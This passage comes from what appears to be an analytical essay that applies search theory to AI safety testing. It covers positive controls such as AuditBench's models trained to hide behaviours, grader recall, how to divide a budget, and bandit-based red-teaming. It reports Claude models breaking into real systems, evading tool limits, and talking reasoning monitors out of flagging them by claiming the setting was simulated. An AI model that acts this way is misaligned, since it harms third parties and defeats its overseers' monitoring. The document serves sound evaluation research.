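A null result on the model under test can't show whether the test is weak or the behaviour is absent. To measure b(z), the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the behaviour. The evaluator runs the full test procedure on the control several times and counts how many runs reveal the behaviour.

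The earlier example assumed that a round of testing would flag a dangerous model 60% of the time. An evaluator might get that figure from 12 successes in 20 runs on a control. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 36% to 81%. A null result would therefore lower a 20% suspicion to between 5% and 14%, instead of the 9.5% calculated before. The example's 5% false alarm rate would have to come from a negative control, a model known not to have the behaviour.

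Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a large set of positive controls, *AuditBench*, by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them to keep the secret, either with a milder method that rewarded discreet answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

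The auditor was another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned the target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if an automated judge decided any of the ten guesses was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of every target model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 audits per set.

With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of its audits. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having the target continue raw text outside the chat format, using many varied openings that a helper model supplied. Without the helper model, the technique did no better than chat. Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped with some models, but none matched the best tool that only supplied text and read the output. One of these internal tools, which tried to steer the target towards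 honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

The 35.5% average covers very uneven results. With chat alone, the auditor found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When the auditor could read summaries from Petri, an automated tool that holds longer test conversations, it found the deference in 41 audits and the concern for animal welfare in 37. Its overall success rate with the summaries was 30.9%, slightly lower than with chat alone. An evaluator who chose tools by their average success rate would discard Petri, although it more than doubled the detection rate for deference.

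For the same reason, an evaluator can't calculate from the 35.5% that four audits would find a hidden behaviour 83% of the time. Four audits would almost certainly find the concern for animal welfare, might well miss the deference, and wouldn't help with a behaviour that the auditor never finds.

AuditBench also shows why the evaluator should test the whole procedure and not its parts. Some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour when the researchers tested them separately, but did not help the auditor. The auditor used them too little, failed to pick out the relevant evidence, or did not turn the evidence into the right guess. A success in this experiment also does not mean that an evaluator would have known the answer, because the auditor submitted ten guesses and in practice somebody would have to check them all.

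### Planted and natural behaviours

A control measures the right k only if the planted behaviour is about as hard to find as a natural one, and there is reason to think it is often easier, because training can leave traces. On models trained from documents, the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in more than 80% of audits under both kinds of secrecy training. On models trained from demonstrations, its advantage was modest, and it largely disappeared under the stronger secrecy training. A detection rate can therefore depend heavily on how the control was built.

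The researchers also checked every planted behaviour with 50 scenarios meant to elicit it. A behaviour that occurred once in 100,000 responses would not have shown up in this check, so the set provides little evidence about extremely rare behaviours. The auditor also knew there was something to find, which a real evaluator does not know.

A planted behaviour may be harder to find in other respects. A model with a natural fault has not necessarily been trained to deny it, and the fault may leave evidence in training records or earlier models. No experiment described here compares matched planted and natural behaviours, so it remains uncertain which kind is harder to find, and by how much.

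Real incidents can supplement planted controls. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were meant to run offline, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never tried an exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world.

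Once Anthropic built such an exercise, the behaviour was easy to find. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. At 30% per run, nine runs would give a 96% chance of seeing such an action at least once. The earlier checks had failed because they lacked the right conditions, not because there were too few of them. Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulated exercise predicts behaviour on real systems.

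A failed control is therefore more informative than a successful one. If a procedure can't find a planted behaviour, we have little reason to trust its null results. If it succeeds, the measured rate may still overestimate how often it would detect a natural behaviour. A careful evaluator would use controls trained in several ways, plan with the lowest detection rate among them, and add replays of past incidents. The rate also applies only to the procedure that produced it because, as Kaur points out, changing the scoring rule or the sampling method changes the elicitation rate even when the model stays the same.

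### The grader as part of the detector

A test finds a behaviour only if the behaviour occurs and someone recognises it. The U.S. Coast Guard makes the same distinction for searches at sea, where a blip on a radar screen counts as detection but not yet as recognition. The International Ice Patrol's airborne radar picks up ships as well as icebergs, and its operators tell them apart by calculating each object's course and speed from overlapping sweeps.

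The chance that a test detects a behaviour is the probability of eliciting it multiplied by the grader's recall, which is the share of true instances the grader catches. In the Broadwater study, the automated grader had a recall of 76.0% against the hand-graded sample. At that recall, the grader would detect a behaviour that appears in 1% of responses in only 0.76% of them, and the evaluator would need about a third more responses than with perfect recall to have the same chance of finding it.

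This assumes that the grader's misses are random. If a grader with 90% recall misses each instance independently, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of three instances. But if it always misses one form of the behaviour, more instances of that form don't help. Anthropic found a miss of this kind when it tried new monitors on the records of its incidents. The monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had argued in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this argument.

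False alarms take time to check. Suppose that a million transcripts contain 10 true cases, and that a grader catches 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will produce 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all takes about 168 hours. The evaluator has to set that time aside before the search starts, because a flag doesn't count as a finding until someone has checked it.

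An evaluator who can check only 100 of these flags, chosen at random, has a 61% chance of finding at least one true case. A second automated grader that kept 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones would leave about 8 true and 50 false flags, which would take less than ten hours to check. This calculation fails if both graders make the same mistakes, as two copies of one model might.

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common the behaviour is. The automated grader in the Broadwater study had a precision of 81.1% on the 200 hand-graded responses. Its reported scores imply that about 96 of the 200 were truly unsafe, a far higher proportion than in the benchmark as a whole. An evaluator searching for something that occurs once in 100,000 responses can't expect 81% of flags to be correct.

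Routine monitoring has the same constraints. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's monitors covered all of one kind of agent reasoning and 25% of the significant actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. A behaviour that occurred 100 times in that last group would have an 18% chance of reaching the monitor at least once. After automated filtering, researchers reviewed about 50 cases a week. At that pace, the thousand or so flags in the example would take about 20 weeks to review.

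### Searching existing records

Developers keep records of past tests, which they can search without running new queries. Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Within a day, staff identified three incidents in six runs. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in the company's files for about three months. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions either.

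The review missed a fourth incident, from January, because its automated search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic identified these transcripts only in August, while gathering records for METR. The chance of detecting an incident therefore depends on which transcripts the grader receives as well as how accurately it grades them.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts because a person spending one minute on each would have needed about 153,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

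The search found all four known incidents, which served as a small positive control. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about one time in twenty. The same outside company also built the tests that produced all four, so the incidents may have been alike in ways that made them easy to find together.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic judged the impact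 minimal. These cases do not contradict the September result, which ruled out only further incidents of similar or worse severity. But they show that the detection rate of a records search applies only to a stated behaviour, so "breaking into systems" and "getting round restrictions" need separate rates.

### Detection rates for the office agent

For the office agent, suppose the evaluator trains several controls to use unauthorised access in each region and keeps the lowest detection rate for that region. One unit of effort is the work of running one short test and checking any flags. The figures are illustrative.

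| Region | Behaviour appears in a test | Grader catches it | Detection per test | Cost per test | k per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 10% | 50% | 5% | 10 units | about 0.005 |
| Coding with passwords | 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 1 unit | about 0.02 |
| Web tasks | 1.25% | 80% | 1% | 1 unit | about 0.01 |
| Other languages | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 1 unit | about 0.005 |

Long tasks bring out the behaviour most often, but each takes ten times as much effort as a short one, and the grader misses half the instances in their records. If the behaviour is there, the chance of finding it with 100 units of effort is 40% in long tasks, 87% in coding with passwords, 63% in web tasks and 39% in other languages.

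The unlisted region has no row, because nobody can build a control for a behaviour they haven't thought of. Tests aimed at the other regions might reveal such a behaviour by accident, but the evaluator cannot measure how often, so the cautious assumption is that they never do.

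## Dividing a fixed budget among the regions

An evaluator who has a prior weight and a detection function for each region can calculate the best way to divide a fixed budget. Let p_j be the prior weight of region j, b_j its detection function and z_j the effort spent there. The evaluator chooses the efforts to maximise

P = p_1 b_1(z_1) + p_2 b_2(z_2) + ... + p_n b_n(z_n)

No effort can be negative, and the efforts must add up to the budget, T. P is the probability of finding the behaviour, assuming that the model has it and that it lies in exactly one region.

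### The equal-return rule

In the best plan, one more hour adds the same amount to P in every region that receives any effort, and no more than that in regions that receive none. Otherwise, the evaluator could raise P by moving an hour from one region to another.

A Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for maximising a quantity under a constraint, turns this into a formula. Write λ for the amount that one more hour of budget would add to P, and form

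L = Σ p_j b_j(z_j) − λ(Σ z_j − T)

where Σ means the sum over all regions. Setting the derivative of L with respect to z_j to zero gives p_j b_j′(z_j) = λ for each region that receives effort. With the exponential detection function, this becomes

p_j k_j exp(−k_j z_j) = λ

and therefore

z_j = (1/k_j) ln(p_j k_j / λ)

if p_j k_j is greater than λ, and z_j = 0 otherwise. The product p_j k_j is roughly what the first hour in region j adds to P. If even that is worth less than λ, the region gets nothing. To find λ, the evaluator starts with a value so high that no region qualifies, and lowers it until the efforts add up to T.

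Richardson gives a short proof that no other plan does better. Suppose that, for some λ, the effort z_j in each region maximises p_j b_j(z) − λz. Adding these quantities over all regions gives P − λT, so no other plan can give a larger value of P − λT. Plans with the same budget have the same λT, so none of them can have a higher P.

Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, describes Koopman's original version for two regions. It already had the budget threshold below which all the effort goes to the more promising region. Nakai (1987), in *Continuous-Time Search Model with Improvements of Detection Rates*, gives the solution for any number of regions and credits it to Charnes and Cooper, who published it in 1958.

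### A worked example

The office agent example has an unlisted region and tests of unequal length, so a simpler case comes first. Suppose another agent might switch off safety checks that get in its way. Experts have 400 hours to look for this behaviour, and they divide the behaviour space by what the agent is working on: software projects (A), company databases (B), customer accounts (C) or industrial equipment (D). Realistic tests for D are slow to build and run, so the detection rate there is low.

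| Region | Prior weight | k per hour | Gain from the first hour | Best split | Chance of finding the behaviour if it is there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.50 points | 219.5 hours | 89% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.125 points | 161.8 hours | 55% |
| C | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.06 points | 18.7 hours | 7% |
| D | 0.10 | 0.001 | 0.01 points | 0 hours | 0% |

The gains are in percentage points of P. At the best split, λ is about 0.00056, so a 401st hour would add about 0.056 points if the experts spent it in A, B or C, but only 0.01 points if they spent it in D.

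The plan finds the behaviour with probability 0.594. Simpler plans do worse:

| Plan | Hours in A, B, C, D | Overall chance | Chance if the behaviour is in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 219.5, 161.8, 18.7, 0 | 0.594 | 0% |
| In proportion to prior weight | 200, 100, 60, 40 | 0.567 | 4% |
| Everything in A | 400, 0, 0, 0 | 0.491 | 0% |
| Even split | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0.473 | 10% |

Splitting by prior weight is a good rule of thumb. It would need about 448 hours to match what the best plan achieves in 400. The even split does worst because it spends half the budget on the two regions where the experts least expect to find anything.

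Moderate errors in the inputs leave the split close to optimal. If the true rate in A were 0.005, half the assumed value, the planned split would have a 48.3% chance of finding the behaviour, compared with 49.0% for the best split at that rate. The error has a much larger effect on what the experts believe afterwards, since they would think they had a 59% chance of finding the behaviour when they had only 48%.

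### Building the plan hour by hour

The experts can reach the same split without solving for λ by putting each new hour wherever p_j k_j exp(−k_j z_j) is currently largest. In the example, the first 139 hours all go to A. By then another hour in A is worth no more than the first hour in B, so the experts start on B too. They put two hours into B for every one in A, because returns fall half as fast in B. They start on C after 359 hours and would start on D only after 1,344.

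This is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best immediate step without looking ahead. It is optimal here because returns diminish, so no hour makes later hours in the same region more valuable. Richardson notes that such a plan maximises the chance of success at every moment and minimises the average time to detection, provided the target doesn't move. If a manager stops the work after 250 hours, the experts will have used those hours as well as possible, and they can carry on from there if the manager extends the budget. Engler reports that Koopman noticed this additive property by 1946 and that James Dobbie later worked out sufficient conditions for it.

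A similar rule works for tests that come in whole units. If one test in region i takes time t_i and finds the behaviour with probability q_i, then after n failed tests there the next one scores

p_i (1 − q_i)^n q_i / t_i

and the evaluator runs whichever test scores highest. Clarkson, Glazebrook and Lin (2018), in *Fast or Slow*, trace this rule to the mathematician David Blackwell. It minimises the expected time to find the target. When all tests take equally long, it also maximises the chance of finding the target within any given number of tests.

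The greedy method can fail badly when returns do not diminish. Suppose two regions each have a weight of 50% and the budget is 40 hours. In the first region, testers must spend 30 hours setting up a simulated company before they can learn anything, but after 40 hours they have an 80% chance of finding the behaviour. In the second, each hour has a 0.1% chance. The greedy method spends all 40 hours in the second region, because the first hour of set-up finds nothing, and succeeds 2% of the time. Spending them all in the first region succeeds 40% of the time. Agent evaluations often have such set-up costs, so evaluators should compare whole blocks of work, including the set-up. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (De Guenin, 1961) extended Koopman's theory to detection functions of any form.

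### The region that gets nothing

The best split gives D no hours, although the behaviour has a one in ten chance of being there. The tests in D are weak, so each hour adds little to the chance of finding the behaviour. The experts would need 693 hours, far more than their whole budget, to have an even chance of detecting it in D if it is there.

Leaving D out is correct if the aim is to find the behaviour anywhere, but P counts every discovery equally. An agent that disables a safety check on a software project may cause an outage, while one that disables a check on industrial equipment may kill people. The formula has no term for this difference. It is also biased against harms that are hard to test for, because a low k counts against a region just as a low prior weight does. The worst harms may well be among the hardest to test realistically.

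The rate of 0.001 is also likely to be the least reliable figure in the table, since the experts have the least experience with industrial equipment. If the true rate were ten times higher, some of the budget should go to D. Without any testing there, the evaluators would not get the evidence they need to correct the estimate.

Reporting only the overall 59% would hide the differences between regions, including that the plan offers no protection against the behaviour in D. The evaluator should also report the chance of detection in each region.

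One possible response is to give every region a minimum number of hours. Spending 100 hours in D and dividing the other 300 by the rule would raise the chance of detection there from zero to 9.5% but lower P from 0.594 to 0.541. To rank models' weaknesses, Saban gave each group at least three tasks and divided the rest of the budget in proportion to group size. With 10 tasks, this method's ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the true one, compared with 0.03 or less for every other method. That advantage had disappeared by 100 tasks, and the weaknesses ranked were failures of ability, which are far easier to provoke than the behaviour in D.

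### Weighting by severity

A more direct response is to multiply each region's term by a severity weight, w_j, and maximise Σ w_j p_j b_j(z_j). The derivation is the same, with w_j p_j in place of p_j. In the example, region D starts to receive hours once a discovery there is weighted about 5.6 times as heavily as one elsewhere.

If D counts ten times as much, the best split becomes 176 hours in A, 75 in B, none in C and 150 in D. The chance of finding the behaviour anywhere, P, falls from 59% to 51%, and the chance of finding it if it is in D rises only to 14%. With a weight of 100, all 400 hours go to D. Weighting doesn't make the weak tests there more effective, so the chance of finding the behaviour if it is in D is still only 33%, and P falls to 3.3%.

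Companies already rank risks in this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the chip maker NVIDIA prioritises hazards by severity, likelihood and controllability. The assessors gave NVIDIA 50% for this and asked it to publish its probability and severity scores, with reasons for them. With those scores and the detection rates, outsiders could check whether a developer's test budget followed its stated priorities.

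Choosing the weights is a value judgement, and evaluators may be reluctant to say that one harm is ten times worse than another. But leaving out the weights treats all harms as equally bad, which is harder to defend when they range from an outage to many deaths. An evaluator can calculate the budget split under several sets of weights and see which regions get effort under all of them.

### Unequal costs and the office agent

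When an hour or a test costs more in one region than in another, the evaluator should compare regions by gain per unit of cost. If a unit of effort in region j costs c_j, the condition becomes p_j k_j exp(−k_j z_j) / c_j = λ.

For the office agent, k is measured per unit of effort, so the detection rates already account for a long task taking ten units. The first long task is more likely to reveal the behaviour than the first coding test (25% × 5% = 1.25%, compared with 40% × 2% = 0.8%). But the chance per unit of effort is 0.8% for coding tests and only about 0.125% for long tasks, so coding tests move ahead of long tasks.

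With a budget of 500 units, the rule gives these amounts:

| Region | Units of effort | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with passwords | 145 | 145 |
| Web tasks | 122 | 122 |
| Long tasks | 208 | about 21 |
| Other languages | 25 | 25 |
| Unlisted | 0 | 0 |

If the agent is dangerous, this plan has a 66% chance of revealing it. Long tasks end up with the most effort because coding tests quickly lose their advantage as more are run.

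The unlisted region gets nothing because the evaluator cautiously assumed that its detection rate was zero. That assumption guards against overconfidence in a null result, but it is a poor reason to do no exploratory testing. The evaluator could set aside 50 units for unstructured red-teaming before applying the rule to the other 450. The chance of success in the listed regions would then fall by 2.3 percentage points. Since the unlisted region has a weight of 10%, this is worthwhile if the 50 units have at least a 23% chance of finding an unlisted behaviour that is there. Nobody can measure that chance beforehand, but evaluators can argue about whether it is at least 23%.

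A region with a high chance of detection and a low search cost may still not be worth searching if the behaviour there would do little harm. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* analyses a search in which each box has its own cost and reward, and the searcher may give up. If the rewards are equal, an optimal searcher either opens a box with the highest ratio of detection chance to cost or stops, but if they differ, an optimal strategy may never open the box with the highest ratio. Iida (1984), in *Optimal Search and Stop in Continuous Search Process*, studies the same combination of costs and rewards when effort is continuous.

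### Several behaviours at once

If several regions may have problems, p_j becomes the separate probability that region j has one. The sum Σ p_j b_j(z_j) is then the expected number of regions in which the evaluator finds a problem, and the same split maximises it. This holds even if problems tend to occur together, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

One test may also reveal several behaviours. A long coding task, for example, might show deception, password misuse or sabotage. The evaluator then adds a term for each behaviour, with its own prior weight, detection rate and severity. Returns still diminish, so the hour-by-hour method still works, although the simple formula for z_j usually doesn't.

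The expected number of problems found differs from the chance of finding at least one. If the four regions in the first example had problems independently with probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 10%, the best split would give an average of 0.594 problems found and a 53% chance of finding at least one. An evaluator who would block the release after any single finding should focus on the chance of finding at least one, while an evaluator who must list every fault for repair should focus on the expected number.

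### Better tests or more tests

An evaluator can also spend part of the budget on raising k, for example by building a more realistic environment or a more accurate grader. Nakai analysed this choice for a searcher with limited time. There is always an optimal plan that makes all the improvements before searching, since an improvement helps only the search that follows it. The searcher should never improve detection in a box that the plan leaves unsearched, or improve anything when time is too short.

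With one region, the calculation is simple. Suppose preparation for c hours raises the detection rate to k + ac, leaving T − c hours for testing. The exponent in the detection function is then (k + ac)(T − c), which is largest when

c = (T − k/a) / 2

If the total time available, T, is less than k/a, the evaluator should start testing at once, without preparing. Suppose region D is the only region, k is 0.001, and each hour of preparation adds a = 0.00001 to it. Then k/a is 100 hours, and with 400 hours available the best plan is to prepare for 150 hours and test for 250. This gives a 46% chance of detection, compared with 33% with no preparation.

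In Nakai's example, larger budgets justify more preparation. There are two boxes equally likely to hold the target, and the first starts with a lower detection rate but is easier to improve. With up to 0.6 units of time, the best plan makes no improvements. With 0.9 units, it spends 0.033 improving the first box. With 3 units, it spends 0.833 improving both, which raises the chance of detection from 87% to 94%.

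In the four-region example, the value of an improvement depends heavily on the region. Raising A's rate by half, from 0.010 to 0.015, would be worth up to 78 of the 400 hours. Raising D's rate tenfold would be worth only 16 hours, because D holds little of the weight. But if a discovery in D counts ten times as much, the same improvement is worth about 300 hours. An evaluator who considers severity only when dividing up the tests will therefore put too little effort into building tests for the worst harms.

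A related choice is between fast tests, such as an automated conversation, and slower, more sensitive ones, such as a session with an expert. Clarkson and colleagues studied this choice for a searcher who wants to minimise the average time to find an object, assuming that each test succeeds or fails independently of the others. They proved that the searcher never needs the fast test in a location where the slow test has at least as high a detection probability per hour. Where the fast test has the higher rate, the slow test can still be the right choice, depending on the other locations. A slow test has a further advantage, which this model omits, if it can elicit behaviours that no fast test can.

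### When a guess is enough

Sometimes the evaluator already knows that a problem exists and needs to identify where it occurs. For example, a customer may have reported that the agent switched off a safety check, but not given enough detail to show which kind of work triggers this behaviour. The developer then has to decide which use to suspend.

In what operations researchers call a whereabouts search, the searcher succeeds either by finding the target or by correctly guessing its location after an unsuccessful search. Tognetti (1968), in *An Optimal Strategy for a Whereabouts Search*, showed that with n equally likely areas and n searches, the best plan leaves one area out. Kadane (1971), in *Optimal Whereabouts Search*, generalised this result by showing that an optimal plan never searches the area the searcher will guess if the search fails. Searching that area would waste time, because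 if the target is there, the searcher will guess correctly anyway.

According to Richardson, the box to leave out is often the one with the highest prior weight. If all four regions in the example had a detection rate of 0.005, the experts should leave A untested, divide the 400 hours among the others and guess A if they found nothing. They would be right 76% of the time.

With the actual rates, the experts should leave out B. A is so easy to test that testing it is better than guessing it. The experts should spend about 266 hours in A and 134 in C, and guess B if they find nothing, which would make them right 78% of the time. If they used the ordinary best split and then guessed the most likely remaining region, which is C, they would be right 73% of the time.

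This strategy suits an investigation after an incident, but rarely a test before release, when the model may not have the behaviour at all. If there is an 80% chance that it doesn't, "nowhere" is the most likely answer and the best guess after an unsuccessful search. Since testers can't search "nowhere", they divide all their effort among the real regions, and the ordinary rule applies again. A guess also gives developers no example of the behaviour to study or fix.

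### Using forecasts to choose between test generators

The allocation rule assumes that the evaluator knows the detection rates. Researchers have tested several methods on language models for allocating effort when these rates are uncertain.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict which of two models would write better test queries for a red-teamer who had a fixed computing budget and wanted to find the query most likely to elicit a dangerous answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku could write between 10,000 and 90,000 queries within this budget. The researchers assumed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the stronger model, used 10 to 100 times as much computing per query, so it could write correspondingly fewer. They took between 100 and 1,000 queries from each model and used a forecasting method to extrapolate to the full budget.

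The forecasts picked the better generator in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the generator that was better more often would have been right in 54%, so the gain was modest. The settings reused the same two generators with different budgets and prices, so they are weaker evidence than 223 independent comparisons.

In many settings the two choices were almost equally good, so a wrong forecast made little difference. When the results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The 54% baseline covers all the settings, not just these, so it doesn't show how much of this accuracy came from forecasting. In one example, Sonnet's queries were more dangerous and improved faster as their number grew, but the forecast correctly favoured ten times as many queries from Haiku. The forecasts tended to overestimate the danger slightly, and more so the further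 they extrapolated. An evaluator could reasonably follow such a forecast when it predicts a large difference, and divide the budget when it does not.

### Learning from results during testing

Other methods use the results so far, instead of a forecast, to choose each test. They treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance exploiting the machine that has paid best against exploring the others.

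*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten generators, each writing harmful requests in a different style, and compared two rules for choosing among them. The ε-greedy rule used the most successful style so far 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule added a bonus for styles with few trials, so that neglected styles were eventually tried again.

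On GPT-4o, an earlier method without this kind of learning succeeded for 48% of harmful requests with one attempt and 82% with ten. UCB succeeded for 30% with one attempt and 93% with ten, because exploration reduced its early successes but improved its later results. According to the study, the method may not find the best style if it has very few queries. These success rates are probably too high, since the study counted a response as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals.

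On Llama 3.1 8B, ε-greedy put 76% of its attempts into one style, while UCB put 17% into the same style. Ziakas and colleagues suggest that the favoured styles reveal each model's particular weaknesses, but the two rules favoured different styles on three of the four models for which they report the split. An early success can lead ε-greedy to keep choosing a style that is merely good enough, so its favourite is weak evidence of where a model is most vulnerable.

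Past results can also guide the order of tests, as long as conditions stay the same. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) used a fixed library of 30 published attacks and allowed up to five attempts per harmful request, stopping at the first success. It compared a fixed order based on past success rates with methods that also used a language model's advice, feedback from earlier requests, or both.

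The method that added only feedback used Thompson sampling, which keeps a beta distribution for each attack's success rate. Before each request, it draws a random value from each distribution and tries the attacks from highest value to lowest. An attack with a past success rate of 60% began with parameters of 4 and 3, giving an average of 57%. After two failures, the parameters were 4 and 5, and the average was 44%. An attack that fails often moves down the order but is still tried occasionally. The method that combined advice with feedback scored attacks by the language model's ranking, then raised or lowered each score according to the attack's successes and failures on earlier requests.

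The table shows the share of requests for which each method succeeded against GPT-5.2 within five attempts.

| Method | No added filter | With the LlamaGuard filter | No added filter and no past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates only | 77% | 19% | 19% (random order) |
| With a language model's advice | 79% | 28% | 55% |
| With feedback | 78% | 25% | 64% |
| With both | 80% | 35% | 61% |

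With no added filter, trying attacks in a fixed order based on past success rates worked almost as well as any other method. When the researchers added LlamaGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful content, success with the fixed order fell from 77% to 19%. The filter made the task harder and also changed which attacks worked best. The top-ranked attack dropped out of the top ten, and the seventh-ranked attack became the best. Advice and feedback together recovered some of the loss. An evaluator should therefore treat detection rates from an earlier model, or from the same model without its current safeguards, as provisional.

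The better methods had drawbacks. Asking a language model to order the attacks took about 12,000 tokens per request, while the attacks themselves took roughly 2,400 to 3,500 when there was no filter. Caching covered about 90% of the input, however. Thompson sampling's results varied by up to 8 percentage points depending on the order of the requests. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all four methods reached 99% within five attempts when they had past data, so careful scheduling could improve results very little.

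### Why rewarding success can leave failures undiscovered

These methods measure progress by the number of successful attacks. That is reasonable for comparing defences or collecting examples for safety training, but it can hinder the search for unknown failures.

Clarkson and colleagues explain that searching boxes for a hidden object is a bandit problem, in which the nth search of box i earns a reward of p_i (1 − q_i)^(n−1) q_i. This reward shrinks with every search of the box, and the process ends when the searcher finds the object. In red-teaming bandits, each success earns a full reward, even if the same weakness has already appeared many times. A red-teaming bandit therefore keeps testing a region while attacks there succeed, whereas the search rule shifts effort to other regions as repeated tests make a discovery in the current one less likely.

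Suppose one region has a known failure that appears in 30% of tests, and another may have an unknown, more serious failure that would appear in 0.5% of tests. Over 1,000 tests, ε-greedy with 10% random choices would assign about 50 to the second region, giving a 22% chance of finding the serious failure if it is there. A standard UCB rule would assign about 80, giving a 33% chance. An evaluator who stopped testing the first region after confirming its failure could run nearly all the remaining tests in the second, raising the chance above 99%.

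A bandit also can't distinguish a safe region from one with a rare failure that hasn't appeared yet, because neither has produced a failure so far. *CART* partly addresses this by gathering broad evidence first, then giving more of its budget to the risk categories that have produced failures. A category whose only failure is too rare to appear in the first stage will still receive less of the budget.

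Finding a failure in a region helps show where to search next, since failures often occur near one another. But the tenth example of a known weakness is less valuable than the first example of a new one. An evaluator can keep using past findings as a guide but count only new kinds of failure as rewards, weight them by severity, and reserve a share of the budget for regions where no failures have been found. Broadwater and Broadwater similarly reserved their follow-up sampling for prompts that had not yet failed.

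## Revising the plan after tests that find nothing

Suppose the experts in the four-region example spend their 400 hours as planned and find nothing. To update the weights, they multiply each region's prior weight by the probability that the tests would have missed the behaviour there. They then divide each product by the total, so that the new weights add up to 100%:

posterior weight of region j = p_j [1 − b_j(z_j)] / Σ p_i [1 − b_i(z_i)]

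| Region | Hours spent | Prior weight | Chance of a miss | Product | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (software projects) | 219.5 | 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.056 | 0.14 |
| B (company databases) | 161.8 | 0.25 | 0.445 | 0.111 | 0.27 |
| C (customer accounts) | 18.7 | 0.15 | 0.928 | 0.139 | 0.34 |
| D (industrial equipment) | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.406, the chance that the plan finds nothing even though the behaviour is there. A has gone from the most likely region to the least likely. D's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.25 although nobody tested it, because the experts now have less reason to expect the behaviour elsewhere.

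These weights assume that the agent has the behaviour, but a null result also makes that less likely. If the experts initially thought there was a 20% chance that it did, the overall chance of finding it in D rises only from 2% to 2.3%.

The next hours should still go to A, B and C rather than D, despite the new weights. The gain from another hour is the posterior weight multiplied by the detection rate. This is about 0.14 percentage points in A, B and C, but only 0.025 in D, where the tests are still weak. Of the next 100 hours, about 18 should go to A, 36 to B and 45 to C. However, there is now a stronger case for building a better test for D. If the experts could raise the detection rate there tenfold, the next hour would be worth more in D than anywhere else, which was far from true at the start.

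### Doubt about the method

The update is only as good as the detection function. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the tests can't work in A at all, perhaps because the agent recognises the simulated software project. The chance of a miss in A is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.111 = 0.378

instead of 0.111. After the same 400 hours, A keeps a weight of about 0.35, while B has 0.21, C 0.26 and D 0.19. A is still the most likely region, despite having received more than half of the effort.

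Of A's remaining weight of 0.35, 0.28 is the chance that the tests don't work there, and 0.07 is the chance that they work but the experts were unlucky. Another hour of the same testing can help only in the second case, so it would add 0.07 percentage points in A, compared with 0.10 in B or C. A is therefore a worse place to repeat the test than B or C, even though it has the highest weight.

The null result also raises the probability that the tests can't work in A from 30% to 47%. Assuming the behaviour is in A, that probability is 79%.

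### Why a different test helps more

If the experts spend another 100 hours on the same test in A, they have a 4.6% chance of finding the behaviour. If they find nothing again, A's weight falls only from 0.35 to 0.32, and no amount of repeating the test could bring it below 0.30.

Now suppose they have a different test that works half as fast and has its own 30% chance of not working, for unrelated reasons. A hundred hours of this test have a 9.6% chance of finding the behaviour, about twice the faster test's chance. If the test finds nothing in that time, A's weight falls to 0.28, and unlimited use of both tests could lower it to 0.11 if they still find nothing.

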